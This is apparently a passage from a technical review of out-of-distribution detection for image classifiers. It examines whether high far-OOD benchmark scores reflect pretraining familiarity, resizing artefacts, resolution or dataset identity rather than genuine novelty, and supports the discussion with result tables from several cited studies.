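Using a total of ten outlier images reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 3.8% to 1.3%. The fine-tuned model did almost as well when all the outliers were grouped into a single extra class, so their individual labels mattered little for it.

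Fort and colleagues' second way was to give CLIP only the names of the outlier classes, using no training images from either dataset. A softmax turns CLIP's match between the image and each candidate name into a probability, and the detector again adds up the probabilities of the ID names.

| ID set | Outlier set | ID names only | Outlier names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
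| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.90% | 99.95% |

For SVHN, the only addition was the word "number", which cut the share of wrongly ordered image pairs from about 7% to 0.3% with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. The two CIFAR pairs have the same AUROC because swapping the ID and outlier sets only replaces p(in | x) with 1 − p(in | x), which leaves the number of correctly ordered image pairs unchanged.

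These experiments show that knowing the outliers can raise the score a lot, but they don't measure how much pretraining overlap contributed to the original scores. Pretraining doesn't specify which of a model's many categories will later count as outliers. CLIP had learned what numbers look like before it was given the word, but its AUROC without the word was only 93%. Knowledge in the model raises the score only if the detector uses it. A detector with an explicit list of names uses it directly, while for one that measures distances between features, the effect depends on how much of the separation learned in pretraining is left.

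### Is broad knowledge cheating?

One reply to the overlap objection is that a deployed system keeps its pretraining. If an animal classifier rejects a house number because the model recognises it as one, the operator still gets a correct warning. Similarly, a radiologist who finds a holiday photograph among the X-rays rejects it because she knows what it is. Salehi and colleagues themselves list using knowledge from pretrained models among the ideas that have helped the field.

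Fort and colleagues give practical reasons for going further and supplying known outliers. Teams that need very reliable detection may be willing to collect a few examples, and a system that is continually retrained can add each outlier it detects to its training data. Sometimes a team knows the names of likely outliers but has no pictures of them.

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, argue that it is impractical to assume the outlier names are given, so their method, ZOC, generates candidate names for each image. They trained a text generator on captioned photographs, and they keep the 35 most probable words at each position in its description. CLIP then compares the image with these words and the ID names together. In their example, the known classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and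 the image shows a boat. The generator doesn't produce "boat", but its other words fit the image better than the six known names do, so ZOC flags the image as an outlier.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC on five near-OOD tasks, most of which split one dataset into known and unknown classes. ZOC averaged 91.0% AUROC, compared with 87.3% for CLIP with MSP. It had trouble with tractors when the known classes included school buses and go-karts.

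ZOC doesn't need the outliers specified in advance, but it still depends on pretraining and captions that cover similar things. The same limit applies to EOE, a method Yang and colleagues describe that uses a large language model's knowledge in place of real outlier data. They also stress that the largest models are still limited by their training data.

The reply is right about familiar outliers. The remaining question is how many of the outliers in deployment will be familiar. If a share w of them is covered by pretraining, the overall AUROC is

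AUROC(deployed) = w · AUROC(covered) + (1 − w) · AUROC(new)

Suppose a detector scores 99% on outliers covered by its pretraining data and 80% on new ones. If 95% of the outliers it encounters in use are covered, its overall score is 98%. If half are covered, its overall score is 89.5%. On a benchmark made up only of covered outliers, it would score 99%, which is about 1 point too high in the first case and 9.5 points too high in the second. The survey's example of a new outlier is COVID-19, which a classifier trained on 14 known chest diseases should flag as unknown. Pretraining data collected before 2019 could not have included it.

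### Outliers that nobody has collected

CLIP's training data contains almost no images that resemble MNIST's handwritten digits, and its developers found that it classified only 88% of the digits correctly, worse than a simple linear classifier applied to the raw pixels. They call it "naive" to hope that a large enough dataset will make everything in-distribution. But this test measured classification rather than outlier detection, and a model that misreads a handwritten 7 may still recognise that it isn't an animal.

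Some benchmarks are designed to use less familiar data. *COOkeD* (2025) uses satellite images as the ID task to leave what it calls CLIP's "comfort zone", but many of its far outliers are still familiar, including those from CIFAR-10, SVHN and Places365.

*ICONIC-444* comes closer, because its makers photographed new objects. They dropped food and other small items through a prototype industrial sorting machine, where a camera captured each one falling against a blue background. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes. In one task, the classifier must distinguish seven kinds of almond product, and the far outliers are non-food items such as glass, stones and cigarette butts. ImageNet can't contain these images and probably has few that look like them, although it may well show other stones.

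Krumpl and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the almond task, and a small convolutional network, ConvNeXt-P, with and without pretraining. The last column gives results for photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, which they call extreme outliers. All values are AUROC.

| Score | ConvNeXt-P from scratch, non-food items | ConvNeXt-P pretrained, non-food items | ViT-B/16 pretrained, non-food items | ViT-B/16 pretrained, photographs |
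|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.6% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| kNN | 88.3% | 92.9% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| ViM | 61.8% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| Gram matrices | 94.8% | 94.1% | 95.6% | 100.0% |

Pretraining improved ConvNeXt-P's detection of the non-food items with three of the four scores, by more than 30 points with ViM. Image overlap can't explain this, and domain overlap probably doesn't. Pretraining therefore seems to provide features that are useful even for outliers it didn't cover. But pretraining made detection worse with Gram matrices, the best of the four scores without it. The share of non-food items missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of almonds rose from 22% to 40%.

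The scores on these new outliers are still far from perfect. At the same threshold, ViT-B/16 missed 24% of the non-food items with Gram matrices and 81% with MSP. Krumpl and colleagues had even used other non-food items to tune the detectors that have adjustable settings, an advantage a deployed system might not have.

With ViM and Gram matrices, the transformer detected the photographs almost perfectly and the non-food items less well, as the overlap objection predicts. But the non-food items share the almonds' background, lighting and camera, while the photographs differ in all three, so memory may play no part in the difference. Familiarity is also not enough for detection. Some of the photographs came from ImageNet, the pretraining dataset, yet with MSP the transformer accepted 86% of all the photographs as almonds.

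## What happens when familiarity with the outliers is varied?

If detectors succeed because pretraining covered the outliers, familiar outliers should be easier to detect than unfamiliar ones. With a classifier on top of frozen features, this holds for models pretrained with labels, but some self-supervised models detect familiar outliers less well. When one group removed the related classes from a 3D-object model's pretraining data, the effect was small and mixed. Detection is often poor on medical and industrial images, which pretraining covers badly, but the ID classes there are unfamiliar too.

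### Familiar outliers, with and without labels in pretraining

Miyai, Yu and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar outliers in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* They argue that familiar outliers are common in practice because a classifier deployed on the web receives the same kinds of images found in the pretraining datasets.

The experiments used frozen features from public networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, some with labels and some with self-supervision. A linear classifier was trained on these features for the ID task, usually CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and MSP was the main detection score.

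The familiar outliers came from ImageNet-30 and ImageNet-20-O, which contain held-out images from 30 and 20 ImageNet-1k classes, respectively. The networks had trained on many other images of the same classes. Miyai and colleagues left out classes that also belonged to the ID task. The unfamiliar outliers were scenes from LSUN and iSUN, plus whichever CIFAR dataset was not the ID set. All of these images were only 32 pixels wide before enlargement, so they look quite unlike ImageNet's photographs, but their content is less foreign because ImageNet-1k also has many cats, dogs and trucks.

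The table shows the average AUROC over the three unfamiliar sets and over the two familiar ones, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. DINO, iBOT, BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2 are self-supervised methods.

| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar outliers | Familiar outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 75.7% | 74.9% | 90.2% |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 78.5% | 77.6% | 59.0% |
| ViT-S | DINO | 76.5% | 76.6% | 60.3% |
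| ResNet-50 | Labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 76.5% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 76.3% | 74.0% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 68.7% | 51.5% |

The labelled transformer scores 15 points higher on familiar outliers than on unfamiliar ones, while DINO scores 16 points lower. On ImageNet-30 alone, the labelled model scores 89.54% and DINO scores 56.62%, which is not much better than chance. A user who checked only accuracy and the unfamiliar outliers would have missed DINO's weakness, because DINO does slightly better than the labelled model on both. The pattern is the same but weaker on CIFAR-10, where the labelled transformer scores 98.2% on ImageNet-30 and DINO scores 80.0%.

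For CIFAR-100, Miyai and colleagues kept 13 of the ImageNet-30 classes, including digital clocks, although CIFAR-100 has a class called "clock". This flaw in the test is too small to matter, because a detector that could only guess on the digital clock images would lose at most about 4 points.

The choice of detection score matters more. With the maximum logit, the labelled ResNet-50 reached 89.1% on CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30, while MoCo v2 fell to 35.8%, so it usually gave the outliers larger logits than the ID images. The DICE score, which uses only the most important weights of the final layer, raised SwAV to 96.7%, close to the labelled model's 98.7%, but MoCo v2 only to 63.7%. When the researchers replaced the linear classifier with a three-layer network and went back to MSP, the labelled model's lead over SwAV disappeared (72.2% against 72.0%). Miyai and colleagues blame the pretraining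 method rather than the detector. That seems right for MoCo v2, but for SwAV the detector is a large part of the problem.

### Clusters and scatter

Their explanation is that labelled pretraining gathers the images of each class into a tight cluster. A familiar outlier class also forms a cluster, which tends to lie outside the regions the classifier assigns to the ID classes. After self-supervised pretraining, images of the outlier class may scatter widely, with some landing well inside the region of an ID class, where the classifier is confident.

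Suppose a classifier has two ID classes with logits x and −x, where x is a single feature, and most ID images lie near 3 or −3. Four images of an outlier class lie at −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The classifier's confidence is at most 0.60 on each, so MSP easily flags all four. If they lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3 instead, their mean is still 0, but the confidence is 0.88 at −1 and 1 and above 0.99 at −3 and 3.

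Miyai and colleagues illustrate this account with a drawing but did not measure how far the outliers scatter. A compact cluster of outliers can also go undetected. If all four images lay close to x = 3, the detector would miss them all. The account must therefore also assume that labelled pretraining places the outlier class away from the ID classes, which is plausible where the labels distinguished the two.

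### Familiar or just sharp?

The familiar outliers also differ from the unfamiliar ones in sharpness. The researchers enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels, which makes them blurry. The unfamiliar outliers are equally blurry, while the familiar ones are sharp photographs. A model could therefore react to sharpness instead of familiarity.

Two further results help separate these factors. One uses photographs from iNaturalist and SUN, which are as sharp as ImageNet's, but the versions used here exclude ImageNet's classes. The table gives MSP results for ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set.

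| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 95.8% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| BYOL | 86.0% | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| SwAV | 81.1% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

Without class overlap, the labelled model scores 6 to 8 points lower and SwAV 6 to 8 points higher, which makes them about equal. This fits the idea that class overlap helps the labelled model and hurts SwAV, though plants and scenes also differ from ImageNet-30's objects in other ways. MoCo v2 still scores well below both on all three sets, so part of its weakness may be with sharp photographs in general.

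The other result comes from ID tasks whose images are also sharp, Food-101 (photographed dishes) and Caltech-101 (various objects). On Food-101 against ImageNet-30, the labelled transformer scored 88.8% and DINO 84.0%. On Caltech-101 against ImageNet-20-O, they scored 98.6% and 94.7%. The gap is therefore 4 or 5 points, compared with 33 on CIFAR-100. Much of DINO's low score on CIFAR-100 probably comes from training a classifier on blurry thumbnails and testing it on sharp photographs. However, MoCo v2 is still 25 points behind the labelled ResNet-50 on Food-101.

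Fine-tuning the whole network nearly removes the difference even on CIFAR-10, where the labelled transformer reached 99.4% on ImageNet-30 and DINO reached 99.1%. MoCo v2 improved from 69.4% to 93.0%. Miyai and colleagues think fine-tuning makes the networks lose information about the outliers. If so, losing that information makes outliers easier to detect, which counts against the view that high scores depend on retaining it. But fine-tuning also adapts the features to the ID classes, which could produce the same improvement without any loss of information.

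Fort et al. and Koner et al. fully fine-tuned their detectors, so we can infer little about them from this weakness of frozen self-supervised models. The weakness also depends on the classifier's decision boundaries, since kNN on the same frozen features detected these outliers almost perfectly on CIFAR.

### CLIP with a linear classifier

CLIP showed the same weakness when Miyai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its image features alone. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and MSP as the score, CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 68.04% on ImageNet-30, compared with 93.42% for a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels. CLIP was the more accurate classifier, at 82.4% against 80.3%.

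They reason that CLIP was trained on so much of the web that most natural photographs are familiar to it, and that familiar photographs scatter through its features as in other models trained without class labels. If so, every outlier set in their CLIP test is familiar, and there is no unfamiliar set for comparison. The blurry ID images are also a problem here. The gap between CLIP and the labelled model was much smaller on Caltech-101, where the ID images are sharp. There, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP scored 86.4% on ImageNet-20-O, and the labelled model scored 97.5%.

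Results from OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP, are another reason to doubt that covering the outliers in pretraining is itself harmful. OpenCLIP's pretraining set had about two billion image-text pairs, five times as many as CLIP's, and should cover the outliers at least as well. Yet OpenCLIP beat CLIP on all five outlier sets, by between 5 and 12 points. However, the larger dataset may have improved the features enough to outweigh any harm from coverage.

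Class overlap thus seems to help models with labelled pretraining and hurt some models without it, at least with frozen features and MSP. A benchmark with many familiar outliers could therefore overestimate one detector's performance and underestimate another's.

### Removing the classes from the pretraining data

Outlier sets always differ in more than how familiar they are to the model, so a more direct test keeps the outliers fixed and changes the pretraining data. *OpenPatch* (Rabino, Alliegro and colleagues, 2023) did this for 3D objects represented as point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface.

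Their network learned to classify about 47,000 shapes in 1,156 classes. The detectors then used its frozen features to compare real scanned objects with synthetic models of the known classes. OpenPatch, their own detector, matches each part of an object to the most similar part of a known one. It flags an object as unknown if the matches are poor or come from many classes, as they might for an object with the legs of a table and the back of a chair.

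For the removal test, the network was pretrained again without any class that was the same as, or related to, a class in the test. The table gives the average AUROC over two choices of known classes. The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the closest known object, and EVM fits a probability distribution to each class.

| Detector | All pretraining classes | Related classes removed |
|---|---|---|
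| Nearest neighbour | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| EVM | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenPatch | 72.0% | 67.1% |

Two of the four detectors got worse and two got better, and the average fell from 64.0% to 63.2%. Rabino and colleagues describe this as a slight overall drop and attribute most of it to the smaller amount of pretraining data. These results show no sign of a large, general benefit from overlap.

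The test is limited evidence about far-OOD detection in images. Rabino and colleagues removed classes related to the known objects as well as to the outliers, so the network learned less about both. No detector exceeded 72% even before the removal, so the result can't show what makes a score of 98% possible. A cleaner test for images would pretrain one transformer on all of ImageNet-21k and another on a copy with only the outlier classes replaced by other pictures. Both models would then have the same amount of data and the same knowledge of the ID task.

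### Medical images

Another approach is to test on images that pretraining covers poorly. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, built three medical benchmarks and tested 24 detection scores on each:

- Cells: the classifier recognises dividing cells in stained tissue and tells them apart from lookalikes. The far outliers are cervical and breast cells from samples prepared with other stains.
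- Surgery: the classifier names the instrument in a video frame of a gallbladder operation or answers that there is none. The far outliers show growths in the bowel and eye operations.
- Brain scans: the classifier distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing. The far outliers are scans of the heart and abdomen.

The networks were convolutional. They were pretrained on ImageNet-1k for the first two tasks and on videos of human actions for the third, then fully fine-tuned. The results show what happens when neither the task nor the outliers resemble the pretraining data, but they don't measure vision transformers. All values are AUROC.

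| Score | Cells, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain scans, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.9% | 50.2% | 32.5% | 78.5% |
| kNN | 90.2% | 55.4% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.9% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 100% |
| ViM | 84.8% | 81.1% | 55.3% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 100% | 97.1% | 98.5% | 100% |

In the surgery results, four of the five scores do worse on far outliers than on near ones, and two are well below chance. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the classifier answered "no instrument" more confidently for the bowel images than for frames from the gallbladder operations. This answer is usually correct, since only ten of the 1,000 bowel images contain an instrument. A class defined by the absence of something will fit many unrelated pictures, however much pretraining the model has had.

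The perfect scores on brain scans also call for caution, because they come from fewer than fifty outlier scans. So do the results in the last row of the table, which are for the all-layer detector. It combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer, with weights fitted on validation data that included outliers. Gutbrod and colleagues call its results potentially misleading because the detector relies heavily on changes in how the images were made. It separated tumour cells almost perfectly when the scanner, the institution and the species all differed from the ID data, but did much worse when only the type of tumour differed.

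In such benchmarks, both the outliers and the ID classes are unfamiliar, so either could explain the low scores. The model may represent ID classes such as dividing cells or surgical instruments poorly. To separate the two causes, a benchmark has to vary the familiarity of the outliers while keeping the ID task the same.

### Industrial images

ICONIC-444, the dataset from the sorting machine, allows a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar outliers. Its almond task and the non-food items that serve as far outliers are unfamiliar to models pretrained on web photographs, while the ordinary photographs from ImageNet and similar datasets are familiar.

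Pretraining helped most with the familiar outliers, at least when Krumpl and colleagues used MSP. Pretraining the small convolutional network ConvNeXt-P on ImageNet raised its AUROC by 36 points on ordinary photographs, from 57.5% to 93.9%, and by 15 points on the non-food items. Krumpl and colleagues attribute part of the larger gain to overlap, because the photographs include ImageNet test images.

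The results for synthetic images, such as noise, stripes and plain colours, weaken this explanation because these images have no counterpart among ImageNet's classes. On them, pretraining raised the AUROC from 61.1% to 93.9%, almost as large a gain as on the photographs. With kNN, the gain was slightly larger on the synthetic images (7 points) than on the photographs (6 points). Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from better general features, and little, if any, from having seen the outliers.

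Pretraining hardly improved the best result on the non-food items. At a threshold that accepts 95% of almonds, the best pretrained combination, ViT-S/16 with Gram matrices, missed 19.7% of these items, compared with 22% for ConvNeXt-P trained from scratch.

Even a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is too strict for a sorting machine, since it would throw away one good almond in twenty. Krumpl and colleagues therefore also report results for a threshold that accepts 99%. Averaged over four food-sorting tasks and two small networks trained from scratch, the Gram detector missed 19.8% of non-food items at the 95% threshold and 36.9% at the 99% threshold. MSP missed 60.7% and 82.5% at the same thresholds. In the almond task, the Gram detector on a ResNet-18 accepted 90.6% of wood pellets, which no person would confuse with almonds.

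CLIP did far worse. With standard class descriptions, it classified 20.3% of the almond products correctly, compared with about 14% for random guessing among the seven classes. Better descriptions raised this to 34.7%. GalLoP, a method that adapts CLIP with a few ID training images, reached 78.5%, while a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 95.5%.

The table shows the detection results, again as AUROC. MCM is essentially MSP for CLIP, and GL-MCM also scores parts of the image. The table includes the fine-tuned ViT-S/16 for comparison.

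| Detector | Other food (near) | Non-food items (far) | Ordinary photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with MCM | 43.7% | 37.5% | 22.9% | 9.6% |
| CLIP with GL-MCM | 43.4% | 36.0% | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| CLIP with GalLoP | 73.7% | 72.8% | 68.8% | 87.3% |
| ViT-S/16 with Gram matrices | 93.4% | 96.3% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

Krumpl and colleagues conclude that CLIP and similar models can't be a universal solution because they fail on specialised images outside their training data. The first two rows suggest a more specific cause. CLIP without training does worse as the outliers resemble almonds less, and scores of 10% to 20% mean that it almost always ranks the outlier as more familiar.

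The likely reason is MSP's known weakness when classes are similar. An almond that matches all seven almond names equally well gets a highest probability of only 1/7, so a photograph that matches every name poorly, but one slightly better than the others, looks more familiar than the almond.

On this reading, CLIP fails mainly because it can't distinguish the ID classes, and its familiarity with the outliers matters little. The results on the ordinary photographs support this. They are the kind of image most familiar to CLIP, yet both untrained methods detect them less well than the unfamiliar non-food items. GalLoP, which distinguishes the almond products much better, also scores lower on the photographs than on the non-food items.

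## Can a detector succeed by recognising the dataset instead of the novelty?

The two datasets in a far-OOD test differ in resolution, file compression, framing and source as well as content, and any one of these differences may be enough to tell them apart. The properties other than content make up an image's dataset identity, which indicates where the image comes from whether or not its content is new.

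Suppose all the ID images are blurry pictures of dogs and all the outliers are sharp pictures of house numbers. A detector that measures only sharpness gets an AUROC of 100%. In use, it would wrongly flag a sharp picture of a dog and accept a blurry house number.

Such cues have raised scores on some widely used outlier sets, and they account for most of the apparent gain from fitting a detector on example outliers. It is less clear how much they help plain Mahalanobis or kNN detectors.

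### Traces of resizing

The ODIN paper released copies of LSUN and ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR size, and these became standard outlier sets. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) found that faulty resizing had left artificial noise in these images.

To show how much the noise gives away, they built a detector that involves no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives the image's total variation:

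TV(x) = sum over neighbouring pixels i and j of (x_i − x_j)²

The abnormality score is the distance from the average of the training images:

s(x) = |TV(x) − average TV of the training images|

Total variation here is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A smooth row of four pixels with values 10, 12, 11 and 13 has a total variation of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. A noisy row with values 10, 30, 12 and 28 has a total variation of 400 + 324 + 256 = 980. Each row's score is its distance from the average total variation of the training rows. If that average is 50, the smooth row scores 41 and the noisy row scores 930.

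Tack and colleagues also remade both outlier sets with a correct resizing procedure. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The second column is for an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier. The third is for their own method, CSI, a form of contrastive training that also teaches the network to tell an image from rotated copies of itself.

| Outlier set | Pixel smoothness alone | Classifier with MSP | CSI |
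|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original copy | 95.7% | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, original copy | 90.5% | 88.3% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8% | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 89.2% |

On the original copies, a score based only on pixel smoothness beats the trained classifier. On the corrected sets, that score does about as well as guessing, or slightly worse. CSI also does much worse on the corrected sets. On LSUN, it puts 9.7% of outlier-ID pairs in the wrong order, up from 2.5% on the original copy.

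The noise may not explain the whole drop, because the corrected sets also contain different photographs, and the corrected ImageNet set comes from only 26 classes. But the collapse of the smoothness score leaves little doubt that the original copies were easy to detect because of the noise rather than their novelty. It also makes it more likely that traces of resizing helped the Gram detector reach 99% on shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images.

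Not every detector benefits from the noise, because a cue in the images raises the AUROC only if the detection score responds to it. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* included the original resized LSUN set among its unfamiliar outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, MSP on frozen features reached an AUROC of only 69% to 80% on LSUN despite the noise.

The SVHN row needs a different explanation, because nobody made a mistake in preparing those images. House numbers probably contain larger plain areas than photographs of animals and vehicles, so their pixels vary less. A detector that uses no information about animals or digits can therefore reach 86% on the most common far-OOD test, within three points of the classifier.

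Differences in resolution do not fully explain high far-OOD scores, since Barkley and colleagues removed them from their small benchmarks and still got scores close to perfect. This step matters most for the CelebA faces, because CIFAR and SVHN images are already 32 pixels wide, and it does not remove natural differences in smoothness.

### Sharp photographs against enlarged thumbnails

Resolution may explain another set of perfect scores. Miyai and colleagues dropped the linear classifier and applied the kNN score directly to the same features, to catch the familiar outliers that frozen self-supervised models had missed. The table shows AUROC values, with ImageNet-30 photographs as the outliers except for Caltech-101, where they come from ImageNet-20-O.

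| Frozen network | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, kNN | Food-101, kNN | Caltech-101, kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 79.98% | 100.00% | 99.94% | 97.93% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 49.23% | 100.00% | 99.77% | 96.36% |
| ViT-S, labels | 89.54% | 100.00% | 99.81% | 98.56% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 56.62% | 100.00% | 99.85% | 97.89% |

A value that rounds to 100.00% means the detector misorders at most one pair in 20,000. With the same MoCo v2 features, one detector does no better than guessing and another makes almost no mistakes.

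Miyai and colleagues attribute this to features rich enough to distinguish individual images, not only classes. The kNN score uses this information without going through the classifier's decision boundaries.

They did not test another possible explanation, that kNN detects sharpness. The stored CIFAR images are all blurry from enlargement, so a sharp photograph could be far from all of them regardless of its content. If so, the perfect score would be weak evidence that kNN detects new content.

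The other ID sets give mixed evidence. Caltech-101 photographs are sharp, and the kNN score drops to between 96% and 99%, as expected if sharpness had been helping. But Food-101 is also sharp, and its scores stay above 99.7%. Plates of food may be easy to tell from other objects, while Caltech-101 covers many kinds of objects and so has more in common with ImageNet. Shrinking the ImageNet photographs to 32 pixels and enlarging them again, as Barkley and colleagues did with their images, would help settle the question.

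### How easily a network can name the dataset

A network can also identify which dataset an image came from when the images are undamaged and similar in resolution. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained one to do this with three very large and varied collections: YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (images from a general web archive).

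After training on a million images from each collection, the network correctly identified which collection 84.7% of new images came from, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

Liu and He checked that the network had found real differences and had not just memorised its training images. They drew three random sets from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise small training sets perfectly, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance level for three sets.

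One of their experiments used a setup similar to kNN and Mahalanobis detectors. They took a vision transformer pretrained to reconstruct masked ImageNet-1k images without labels, froze its features and trained a single linear layer on top. This layer identified the correct collection for 76.2% of images. Frozen features can therefore contain a lot of information about an image's source, even if the model never saw these collections in pretraining. This does not prove that a kNN or Mahalanobis detector would respond to the source, because the linear layer was trained on labelled examples to identify it.

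*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) tested which cues matter by removing different kinds of information from the same three collections and training a new network each time.

| What the network receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77.4% |
| Only fine detail, in grey | 79.2% |
| Only object outlines | 73.2% |
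| Only a one-sentence caption written by an AI model | 63.8% |
| Only the average colour | 48.5% |

Compressing and rebuilding the images should remove most traces of file format and resolution, but it lowers accuracy by less than five points. A classifier given only captions is still nearly twice as accurate as guessing, so the collections differ in what they show as well as in how the images were made. For example, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has many digital graphics. When Zeng and colleagues cut the images into patches 16 pixels wide and shuffled them, accuracy barely changed, so small local patterns are enough to tell the collections apart.

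*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) concludes that resolution, rather than content, is probably the main cue models use to tell image collections apart. Its three models, from different architectural families, made most of their mistakes on images whose resolution was common in more than one collection.

The two findings can both be right. A network may rely on resolution when it is the easiest cue and use other cues when it is not available. When Liu and He reduced every image to 64 pixels, accuracy at identifying the source dataset fell only from 84.7% to 78.4%, and at 32 pixels it was still 68.4%. Equalising resolution is therefore a sensible precaution for an OOD benchmark, but a network can still often tell which dataset an image came from.

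### Style against content

A better precaution is to take the outliers from the same source as the ID images. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) does this for ImageNet-1k by taking its outlier classes from ImageNet-21k, whose images were collected through the same process. It also removes classes that overlap with the ID classes. The outliers should therefore differ from the ID images almost only in what they show.

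They tested nine detection scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the scores. In the first two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet-1k photographs. In the last column, the ID images are sketches of ImageNet-1k classes and the outliers are the ImageNet-OOD photographs.

| Score | Photographs vs OpenImages-O | Photographs vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
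|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| kNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

On OpenImages-O, which comes from a different source, ASH beats the MSP baseline by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, none of the nine scores beats MSP by as much as a point. Part of the newer scores' success on OpenImages-O may therefore come from detecting the change of source. But the two outlier sets also contain different objects, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the source.

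A sketch of a known class should count as in-distribution, but every score tends to rank it as more abnormal than a photograph of an unknown class. With kNN, this happens in about 74% of sketch-photograph pairs. MSP is the least affected.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the result for sketches could be explained by their greater distance from the training images. They used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They measured the distance from each ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD image to the nearest ImageNet-1k photograph, using the features of a separate self-supervised network. Among images at similar distances, ViM, the energy score and ReAct, which cuts off unusually large activations, still flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD.

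A further test used networks with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so nothing is ID for them and a sound detector should perform at chance. Detectors on these networks stayed near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred photographs as outliers and scored noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs. The scores can therefore respond to blur and noise before the network has learned anything, much as the smoothness score does.

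Whether a reaction to style is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. A classifier trained on photographs often misclassifies sketches, and an operator may want a warning about them. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted every misclassified image as an outlier. MSP was then the best of the nine scores in every comparison, so sensitivity to style did not make the newer scores better than MSP at predicting mistakes.

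These networks were all convolutional and had no large-scale pretraining. The results show what can affect common detection scores, but the effect may be larger or smaller for pretrained transformers.

### Detectors fitted on outliers

Dataset identity distorts results most when a detector learns from example outliers. Researchers usually test such a detector on other images from the same outlier dataset. Good results there show that it has not just memorised individual images, but it could still have learned to recognise the dataset.

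Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the difference. They split every outlier dataset into two halves and scored each detector twice on the same test images:

- w(t) is the AUROC on one half of dataset t after fitting on the other half of t.
- h(t) is the AUROC on the same test half after fitting on all the other outlier datasets, without t.

The ID images are the same in both cases. The inflation is the average loss:

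I = average over outlier datasets t of [w(t) − h(t)]

If a detector scores 98% on textures after fitting on other textures but 90% after fitting on plants and scenes, its texture score is inflated by 8 points.

For ImageNet-1k, Lee and Kang used the five outlier sets of OpenOOD and 11 public networks, including several vision transformers. For CIFAR-100, they trained six convolutional networks from scratch and used six outlier sets. The table gives average AUROC values.

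| What the researchers fit | ImageNet-1k, same dataset | ImageNet-1k, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, chosen on a validation set | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| Linear combination of 13 summary scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Linear fit on whitened features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
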